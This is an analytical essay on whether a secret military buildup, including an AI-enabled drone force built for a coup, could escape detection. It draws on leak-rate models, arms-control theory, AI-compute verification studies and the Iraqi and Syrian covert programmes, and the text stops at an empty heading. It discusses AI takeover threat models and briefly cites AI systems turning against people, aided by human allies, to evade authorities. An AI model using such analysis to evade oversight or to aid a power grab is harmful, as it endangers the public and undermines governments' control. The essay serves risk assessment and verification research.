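# Can a secret military-industrial buildup stay hidden? What states and open-source investigators detect, and how fast

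## What it means for a military buildup to stay hidden long enough

A military buildup is the production or gathering of enough weapons, people and supplies to change who can coerce whom. States have often tried to hide buildups from their rivals, who have responded with spies, satellites, export controls and inspection treaties. Since satellite images became commercially available, journalists and researchers outside government have joined the search. Their work is called open-source investigation, meaning research that uses public or purchasable material such as satellite images, trade records and leaked files.

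Some people who argue that AI could let a small group seize power have raised a newer concern, that a secret factory might produce an autonomous force of armed drones or robots that can carry out missions with few or no human operators. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, lists a "rapid, secret build-out" as one route to a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described one version in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which a company runs a few automated factories that seem to make industrial robots but actually make many tiny military drones.

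Whether a secret buildup could work depends on how long the secret has to last. If a plant needs eighteen months to produce a usable force, and the authorities need nineteen to notice it, understand it and close it, it has stayed hidden long enough. Faster production therefore helps a builder in the same way as better concealment, and much of the argument about AI concerns speed. Forethought expects that a single project's AI systems could put more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

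### The sceptical argument

The same report fairly summarizes the case against its own argument. Building a significant force today is "inherently slow and visible" and needs many people over a long period. The authorities would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. Even people who worry about AI and power find this persuasive. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks its subject among the world's most pressing problems, yet calls the route that includes a secret military force "even more sci-fi" than a coup carried out with the state's own AI systems.

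Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. A force large enough to coerce a government needs industry.
2. Industry leaves signatures, which are measurable traces such as heat, electricity use, traffic, construction or purchases.
3. Observers see the signatures and understand them.
4. Authorities stop what they have understood.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time. The premises are surely correlated, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how an argument made of plausible steps can be weaker than it sounds.

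The first premise depends heavily on how large a buildup must be. Davidson guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough, because past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions to take symbolic targets and deter everyone else. The guess also assumes an AI that is very good at political strategy. The premise plainly fails for small numbers of weapons. An article from the World Economic Forum (2022) found no obvious way to stop people making a few autonomous weapons at home, though it judged that these would not be a very different threat from the remotely piloted weapons that non-state groups can already use. The disputed range lies between a workshop's output and an army's. Relevant evidence includes estimates of the floor space, materials and power needed to build several thousand drones, and the record of drone workshops in places under heavy surveillance.

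Design work may leave hardly any detectable trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties covered, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Manufacturing leaves more traces, and automation would remove only some of them. Forethought argues that production without human workers would make secrecy far easier, and it would certainly remove witnesses, but the robots would still need a building, electricity, components and lorries. The useful evidence for this second premise is therefore physical: power and heat measurements, freight, construction, what outsiders have learned about Russia's drone factory at Alabuga, and the history of underground plants.

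The third premise combines two claims, one about whether observers see a buildup and one about whether they understand what they see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a contrast from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from other structures, and fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Drone assembly seems closer to the fermenter because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Davidson's other scenario depends on this, because in it a company openly builds up a broad industrial base with public support and switches it to weapons within a few months. Until the switch, observers have no weapons plant to identify. The hidden programmes of Iraq, Syria and North Korea provide evidence of how well observers understand what they see, as do procurement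 trails, sanctions monitoring and the use of decoys.

The last premise concerns what governments do once they know about a buildup, and has little to do with sensors. The evidence for it is how governments have responded, including cases where the people who should have acted were on the builder's side.

### From detection to action

After a buildup leaves a physical trace, several steps must succeed before its factory is closed, and the buildup can survive if any one of them fails. In a hypothetical case, a company leases a disused washing-machine plant on the edge of a provincial city and announces that it will make crop-spraying drones. It also makes armed drones, and will have enough of them in eighteen months.

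Detection means noticing that a site, shipment or activity exists and is unusual. It fails if nobody examines a secret plant closely because it is one of thousands of industrial buildings and has a plausible tenant.

Suppose instead that an analyst notices night shifts and a new loading bay. Identification, working out what the activity is for, can still fail if the analyst files the site under agricultural machinery. A rented factory offers few of the clues that analysts use to infer the purpose of a military site. *NATO Target Reporting Categories*, published by NCAP, a Scottish archive of aerial photographs, gives an idea of these clues. Analysts report the type and direction of antennae, judge the level of activity from vehicles and people, and take nearby anti-aircraft and ground defences as a sign of importance.

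If a customs officer opens a crate and finds parts that belong only in a weapon, the plant's purpose is clear, but investigators still need to establish who controls it, a problem known as attribution. The tenant might be a subsidiary of a subsidiary, and investigators might spend months pursuing a foreign arms dealer who has nothing to do with the plant. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post about AI systems that turn against people, describes a similar difficulty. If the AIs' human allies held the property, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect and respond to, and its scale and nature might stay ambiguous even after the site had drawn attention.

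Timely warning means identifying a buildup early enough, and with enough certainty, for someone to stop it. In the invented case, the warning comes too late if investigators don't identify the right owner until month nineteen. Daley makes the same point about AI agreements, writing that a monitoring system that finds a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

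How certain a government must be is harder to define than how early it must know, because no instrument can set the standard. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a test ban, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

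The last step is for the government to act on what it has learned. Even if the security service knows the full scheme in month ten, the plant may keep running because a prosecutor wants more proof or a minister accepts the company's claim that the machines are for farms.

### Sensors, sources and records

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and clear sky. The best commercial ones resolve details smaller than a metre. NCAP's *The National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS)* describes the scale analysts use to grade aerial images by how much detail they can make out. At level 2, analysts can detect large buildings. At level 3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, they can also detect features such as a cleared security strip around a sensitive facility and the spoil heaps and rail spurs of underground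 mining. Even a good image of a roof may not show what work is being done beneath it.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Repeated passes can reveal new structures, disturbed ground or slight subsidence. The images take more skill to read than photographs.

Thermal sensors measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, which can help show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day. It also warns that satellite imagery may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, so investigators may detect a building without being able to identify it.

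Signal interception, the collection of radio, telephone and data traffic, can reveal plans, names and orders that pictures lack, if the people involved communicate in a form the listeners can collect and read. States refer to interception, satellites and other remote sensors together as their national technical means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised the use of such means and forbade the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring.

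Human sources include recruited spies, employees who speak up, contractors and neighbours. They are often the quickest way to learn what a building is for, but they can be mistaken or dishonest. Some authorities pay for information. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting monetary sanctions. Three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million.

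Trade and financial records show what a project buys. Customs officers can look for imports that exceed any known need, and banks report suspicious payments. Records can also show the most that could be hidden, even before anyone has found a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The number of unaccounted-for chips limits how large a secret cluster could be. A similar count for drones would probably give a looser limit, since motors and batteries come from many more makers and go into many more products.

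Inspectors inside a building can count machines, take samples and question staff. No remote method establishes a site's purpose as well. But inspectors can enter only if someone lets them in or a court sends them.

### Watching a site and searching a country

Most impressive satellite analysis starts with a site whose location is already known. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses imagery to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits. When analysts know where a site is, they can compare this month's image with last month's to see what has changed.

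Searching a whole country for a secret weapons plant is different from watching a known site, and it is difficult mostly because even a low error rate produces many false positives. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which is the plant, and a screening method always flags the plant but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 1,000 harmless buildings along with the plant. Inspectors choosing at random from that list would have to visit about 950 buildings for a 95 per cent chance of finding the plant. A cue, which is a lead from a person or a document that tells analysts where to look, is valuable because it can let them watch one site instead of searching the country.

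If the builder instead uses ten plants, inspectors need only about 260 visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided that the screening still flags every small plant, which it may not. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines a similar problem, AI chips hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses in the United States, and estimates how many random inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. It estimates that a network of very small sites would need about 130 hosts to complete one large training run. Each host adds to the number of people who might reveal the operation.

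Even a large site may escape detection. *How to Catch a GPU* examines what observers could learn about hidden data centres of several sizes on their own, with access to the airspace, or with the cooperation of electricity utilities. Concealing a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, but the paper does not rule it out with full confidence. Data centres are also a favourable case for searchers because they draw a great deal of power in one place, whereas a drone assembly hall would probably draw much less.

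### Who is hiding from whom

A state that hides a buildup from other states controls its own territory, police and customs files, and it can refuse inspectors. Its rivals have the best satellites and interception equipment but no right to enter. They may detect a site early but argue for years about what it is. If they become sure, they can respond with anything from protest and sanctions to bombing. Most of the well-documented history concerns this kind of hiding, so applying it to companies and conspirators requires care.

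A private group hiding from its own state is in nearly the opposite position. The government may never have pointed a satellite at the plant, but it can demand electricity bills, tax returns, building permits and import declarations, and its officers can search the plant with a warrant. Once officials have a well-founded suspicion, they could confirm it or rule it out in an afternoon. The group is protected by looking like an ordinary business that nobody has a reason to investigate, so how long it stays hidden depends mostly on how long detection and identification take.

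A faction is a group inside a state that uses the state's resources to pursue its own aims. Forethought's example is a head of state or senior officer who abuses procurement procedures to build a personal guard. Such a person may not need to hide the factory, because the secrecy rules for legitimate weapons programmes cover it, and the auditors and security services who might object may report to members of the faction. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, similarly imagined a company allied with a president who could choose not to enforce weapons laws against it. Davidson agreed, and added that the company's products could be passed off as general-purpose robots. In these cases, the faction or company has to conceal whose orders the force will follow. Foreign governments might have excellent pictures of the plant and still mistake it for an ordinary state arms factory.

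## Formal models of hiding and finding

The simplest model of a secret buildup needs only two quantities. Let T be the number of years the secret has to last, and let h be the exposure rate, which for small values is roughly the chance per year that someone discovers a still-hidden project. If h never changes, the chance of staying hidden throughout is

exp(−hT)

The formula comes from dividing time into short intervals. A project stays hidden for a hundredth of a year with probability 1 − h/100. To stay hidden for a full year, it must last a hundred such intervals in a row, and multiplying their probabilities gives a number very close to exp(−h).

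The hypothetical drone plant, which takes eighteen months to build, has a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden if the exposure rate h is 0.46 per year, and a 90 per cent chance if h is 0.07. The chance depends only on h multiplied by the build time T, so halving the build time helps the builder as much as halving the exposure rate.

Speed becomes more valuable than concealment once the authorities need time to respond. If they need six months to close a plant after first noticing it, they must notice an 18-month build within its first twelve months. At an exposure rate of h = 0.46, they have a 37 per cent chance of doing so. Halving the exposure rate lowers that chance to 21 per cent. Halving the build time instead lowers it to 11 per cent, because the authorities then have only three months to notice the plant. They can't stop a builder who finishes in under six months, even if they notice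 the plant immediately.

The rates of discovery by separate routes add together, so h = h_leak + h_sensor, where h_leak covers insiders who talk and h_sensor covers everything outsiders find through imagery, records and searches. If inspectors visit 500 of 1,000 suspicious buildings a year at random, h_sensor is about 0.5 a year. The target in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a 95 per cent chance of detection within two years, amounts to a rate of about 1.5 a year. The target is set at two years because, on the paper's assumptions about technical progress, a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer training run. In many of the paper's scenarios, the inspectors' workload is similar to that of the US workplace safety regulator, which carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

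The formula assumes a constant detection rate for simplicity. Inspectors who check each building only once would reach 750 of the 1,000 in eighteen months, leaving the plant a 25 per cent chance of staying hidden, compared with 47 per cent under the formula. The builder's activity also changes the rate. If h is 0.05 during a year of design and fitting out, then rises to 1 during six months of production, the plant has a 58 per cent chance of finishing unseen. Nearly nine in ten discoveries would come in the last six months, too late for a response that takes six months.

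### Leaks by insiders

The best-known attempt to put a number on h_leak comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to know whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. The model gives everyone who knows the secret the same small chance p of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident, and assumes that one leak is enough. For N people,

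h_leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to pN when pN is small.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The calculation assumes each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, Grimes assumed a duration of six years and counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, which gives p = 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

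At the PRISM rate, 20,000 people have about a 67 per cent chance of keeping a secret for five years, and 200 people have a better than 99 per cent chance. At the FBI rate, the chance is under 1 per cent for 20,000 people and 79 per cent for 200. For the eighteen-month drone plant, the largest group that keeps the risk of a leak below 5 per cent is about 8,500 people at the PRISM rate and 140 at the FBI rate. Many real factories employ a number between these two, so whether they stay below 5 per cent depends on which rate is used.

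The original formula also had two technical weaknesses. The version for groups whose size changes over time let the cumulative chance of exposure fall as conspirators died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this error, which did not affect groups of constant size, including all those above. The correction did not change the second weakness, which is that h_leak cannot exceed one a year. A conspiracy of 411,000 people, the number Grimes uses for the moon landing, therefore takes 3.7 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. If the rate were pN, it would take less than two years.

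The choice of cases is a more serious problem. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept tends to make p too high. Including Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which international inspectors largely missed despite its big workforce, would probably lower the estimate. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks the generous headcounts outweigh it. Those headcounts certainly make the estimate lower, since it would be 30 times higher if only 1,000 people at the agency had known about PRISM, but nobody knows which error is larger.

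People also do not leak independently, because colleagues share grievances, loyalties and fears. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that a ten-year-old secret is as likely to come out next year as a new one. But this would not hold if, for example, half of all secret projects had workforces that never leaked and the other half leaked at twice the average rate. A large project with a 5 per cent chance of staying secret under the model would then have a chance of just over 50 per cent. A secret that had already lasted ten years would probably belong to the half that never leaked, so it would be less likely than a new one to come out the next year.

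A leak may also fail to expose anything. Before Frederic Whitehurst revealed the FBI's forensic failings, he spent years writing hundreds of letters about them to his superiors, who ignored him.

N includes only people who understand the secret. Workers who believe they are assembling crop sprayers add little to h_leak until they realise what the machines are for. For 200 informed people at the PRISM rate, h_leak is less than one in a thousand per year. The authorities are therefore unlikely to discover such a small group unless the leak rate is much higher or h_sensor is large.

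### When the product looks civilian

How much a sensor reveals depends partly on what the builder is making. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology help explain why states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy.

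Size, shape, materials, production methods and deployment all affect how easily observers can distinguish military technology from civilian technology. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship. Space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology, but in the 1970s the superpowers launched the rockets from open pads and kept the missiles in underground silos at isolated sites. Many military drones, by contrast, look the same as civilian ones.

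Integration matters because inspectors learn about more than the weapons they are sent to inspect. An inspector counting battleships in a shipyard will also learn about the other vessels there. Long-range rockets have few uses, so inspecting them reveals less about the rest of a country's forces and industry.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
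| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone" because a state needs intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would expose too much else. Among the 24 technologies they studied, almost none of those in the dead zone has produced an arms control agreement. They scored the technologies from their own case studies, and they don't claim that technology alone decides whether a treaty succeeds. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that foreign inspectors will ever be routinely present in drone factories.

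The argument applies only partly to a government policing a company on its own soil. Such a government needs no treaty and worries much less about what its own officers might learn inside. But low distinguishability still makes it hard to choose which factories to search.

### Why innocent states also refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state's refusal to admit inspectors is often weak evidence of a hidden buildup. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps the monitoring state win a war. If an inspection that could catch cheating would also reveal that much, no deal may be possible, even if both sides would gain from one.

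Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches. In each period the arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are present. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

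Here S is the value that a deal saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict, G is what the arming state gains from successful cheating compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of investing, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

If λ is 0.1 and δ and k make little difference, the deal can hold with a 20 per cent chance of detection per period as long as S is at least 36 per cent of G. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, S must be at least 69 per cent of G. Inspectors could lower the minimum S by raising τ, but they might also gather information on targets for air strikes or recruit plotters, so the arming state may be safer refusing inspections whether or not it has anything to hide.

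Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany stayed inferior. The powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without the help of inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 partly because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow its government.

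Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of suspected states are hiding a programme, and that 80 per cent of those states and 60 per cent of the others refuse inspection. A refusal then raises the probability that a state is hiding a programme from 10 to only 13 per cent. A refusal is informative only to the extent that the two groups behave differently, and Coe and Vaynman give good reasons to think the difference can be small.

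### A race between concealment and detection

Both sides' tools improve over time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others notice. Their Relative Advantage Index is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the proliferator's capability and D is the detectors'. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30. These numbers have no natural unit. They express the authors' reading of a consensus that detectors are currently ahead.

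P follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools improve quickly before reaching physical limits. D rises in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their monitoring after a crisis. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a "moonshot" case, an early and expensive programme adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

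The model converts the index into a chance of detecting each attempt. That chance is close to 100 per cent when detectors are well ahead and falls to a minimum of 10 per cent when proliferators are well ahead. (One printed equation reverses this relationship, but a later one corrects it and matches the results.) In the model, states together make 0.05 secret attempts a year. In an "opportunistic" variant, the rate can rise to 0.20 once proliferators have a large lead.

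The three growth scenarios for P are Limited AI, Disruptive AI and Transformative AI. In Limited AI, models level off near the ability of a good graduate student, a level that actual progress has already passed. In Transformative AI, capability initially doubles about every seven months. The last four columns give the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| Scenario | Growth rate of P per year | Year P overtakes D, ordinary detection | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, opportunistic | Moonshot, opportunistic |
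|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of attempts is 1.44, the chance of at least one is 76 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain moderate technical progress, but very rapid progress calls for controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons to want the bomb.

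The results without opportunism depend almost entirely on when the curves cross. Each is close to the number of years P spends ahead multiplied by 0.045, which is the attempt rate times the 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. The moonshot barely helps in the transformative scenario because it delays the crossing by only about four months. A reader who doubts the growth curves therefore has little reason to accept the risk figures. Allison and Herzog themselves call the index a heuristic and not a predictive tool.

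Some of their sensitivity claims also call for caution. For example, they write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equations give a reduction of about 6 per cent.

Allison and Herzog calculate the rate of secret attempts by multiplying ten capable states by a 0.5 per cent annual chance each, then compare the result with the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991. That count omits programmes nobody found, which makes secret attempts look too rare. Grimes's model also leaves out undiscovered cases, but there the effect is to make people look too likely to leak.

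Monitors looking for nuclear weapons programs can also concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which usually needs large plants or leaves detectable emissions. Drone production has no equivalent bottleneck for them to watch.

### Forecasting a hidden computing project

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies similar reasoning to AI chips. It describes a deal in which the United States and China jointly slow the development of AI. Its supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent. The group estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate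 is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for any later discovery.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The largest data centres are too big to hide, and sales records from chip designers and manufacturers would lead investigators to most of the remaining chips. Alexander reports that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Over that long, even a modest exposure rate would matter.

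These forecasts are based on judgement. No state has tried to hide chips from such a deal, and the group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects. The standard of "unambiguous" evidence also matters, because American analysts might strongly suspect a diversion long before they could prove it.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader objected that China might sign a deal and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the United States even if the secret project failed.

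In the online discussion of the scenario, another commenter put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent, in a world where governments had already dismantled the chip industry. The commenter didn't specify a period, and the exposure rate depends on it. A 70 per cent chance over five years means h is about 0.24 a year, while the same chance over ten years means about 0.12. The commenter also expected that a hidden AI project would still need to build robots and drone armies, and that others would very likely see them. This assumes that such a buildup would be visible, which the sceptical argument has to establish.

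## Hidden weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and North Korea

Several states have kept large weapons programmes secret for years. How outsiders eventually found them provides a rough check on the exposure rates in formal models. The table counts a project as hidden from the start of work until outsiders knew or seriously suspected its purpose. Some dates are approximate.

| Project | Work began | Purpose identified | Years hidden | What exposed it |
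|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | About 16 | A defector |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
| North Korea's Kangson enrichment plant | 2001 | 2010 by US intelligence, 2018 in public | About 9, or 17 in public | Unknown for US intelligence; in public, a name printed in the press |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 | Photographs from inside the building |
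| North Korea's first Yongbyon enrichment plant | About 2009 | November 2010 | About 1 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France, because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq's leaders then decided to enrich uranium in secret.

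Davis and Kay served on the inspection teams that went to Iraq under a United Nations mandate after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), they estimate that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme cost $5–10 billion over ten years and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The cost is uncertain. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, puts spending on enrichment at more than $1 billion, while Davis and Kay estimate $2–3 billion for a single site.

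Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic isotope separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply than the rest, so they land in a different place. The United States used the method to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. The method takes a lot of labour and electricity, and by the 1980s Western specialists did not expect anyone to choose it. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and blame independent experts as well as governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some experts still found Iraq's choice hard to believe after inspectors began to uncover it.

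Two of the method's attractions for Iraq also made it hard to notice. The country had spare hydroelectric power, so the plants' demand would not strain the grid. Export controls did not cover the materials and machine tools, which any research laboratory could buy. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have aroused suspicion.

Iraq did its early experiments at Tuwaitha, a declared research centre whose reactors the IAEA inspected. The inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not to search the other buildings. The agency could call for special inspections but had never done so, and there is no record of any government asking it to call for one in Iraq.

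In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. It then used copies of the plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat. The main building at Tarmiya measured about 80 by 120 metres. Two buildings beside it held more than 130 one-megawatt transformers, and the site had its own 175-megawatt substation, fed by an underground line from a larger substation several kilometres away. Tarmiya had no visible air defences or rings of fencing to suggest it was important. Inspectors learned only later that the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, which presumably made inner fences less necessary.

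During the war, coalition analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. They learned how important it was partly by accident, when an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Heavy air raids later destroyed both plants, though the coalition did not know it was bombing the centre of Iraq's enrichment effort.

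### The inspections of 1991

The first UN team to visit Tarmiya ruled out both of the wartime guesses. The power supply and the layout of the main building suggested electromagnetic separation. The site's purpose became much easier to identify when an Iraqi who fled the country during the team's visit claimed to have been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project.

Meanwhile, observers had noticed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might be parts of magnets. Inspectors went to look for them at a military site on 23 June, but guards kept them out. From outside the fence, the inspectors could photograph boxed material and hear heavy machinery starting up inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty.

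On 28 June the team arrived at another compound, near Fallujah, without notice. Guards refused entry again but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other members of the team drove 30 kilometres around the compound and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers, then stopped and searched them, but the team kept the film. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes soon afterwards.

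The plant at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators. Eight were running when the bombing began and 17 more were being assembled. The plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent. Its planned output was 15 to 30 kilograms a year at over 90 per cent, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright, however, wrote that the plant was at least a year behind schedule and that problems with the separators made full production unlikely for many years. By both accounts, engineering problems had delayed Iraq more than discovery had.

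The inspectors still had no proof that the uranium was for weapons. In September, a team of 45 led by Kay found bomb design reports in one Baghdad building, and procurement and personnel records in others. The records were across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before agreeing that both sides could copy the documents.

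Even these searches missed a good deal. Inspectors with a legal right to go almost anywhere had worked in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. According to Albright, the inspectors then learned of, among other things, a crash programme, begun in August 1990, to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international safeguards.

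Iraq's workforce can also be used to test Grimes's leak rates. If all 27,000 people had known the secret for nine years, their chance of keeping it would have been about 39 per cent at the rate Grimes calculated from the PRISM surveillance case, and about one in 8,000 at the rate from the FBI case. Many employees must have joined late or known little, so these figures overstate the risk Iraq ran. Even so, the FBI rate seems too high for a programme of this size under a government that punished disloyalty so severely.

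### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the search for Syria's reactor. Information acquired in 2001 showed contacts between senior Syrians and North Korean nuclear organisations. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where the work was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria, and a search of satellite images turned up a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

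By then the outside was complete. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could see no large electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system. They had detected the building but did not identify it until the spring of 2007, when the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground. Some showed the interior, including vertical tubes for fuel and control rods arranged in a pattern like Yongbyon's. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to check that the photographs showed the same building.

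The officials refused to say who had obtained the pictures. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* recounts that Meir Dagan, head of Israel's Mossad intelligence service, told the US national security adviser about the reactor in April 2007, and Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, credited a foreign partner with first identifying it. Hayden argued, in remarks reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), that the CIA would soon have reached the same conclusion anyway, because Syria laid cooling pipes to the river that spring. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who runs the site, was suspicious of this account because it flattered the agency.

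Hayden may well be right about the pipes, but once Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, analysts could see nothing left to do before the reactor started. Imagery alone would therefore have given a few months' warning of a project that had been under construction for six years. Lewis also wondered whether North Korea's help had done more to expose the reactor than to build it. The early clues came mostly from following North Koreans, and a builder with no foreign partners would not have left those clues.

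Analysts also had to infer the building's purpose in part. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the CIA gave its data to a "red team" with orders to argue that the building was not a reactor. When Israel bombed the site in September 2007, American analysts had high confidence that it was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They believed it was part of one because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel and no work on a bomb.

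### North Korea's enrichment plants

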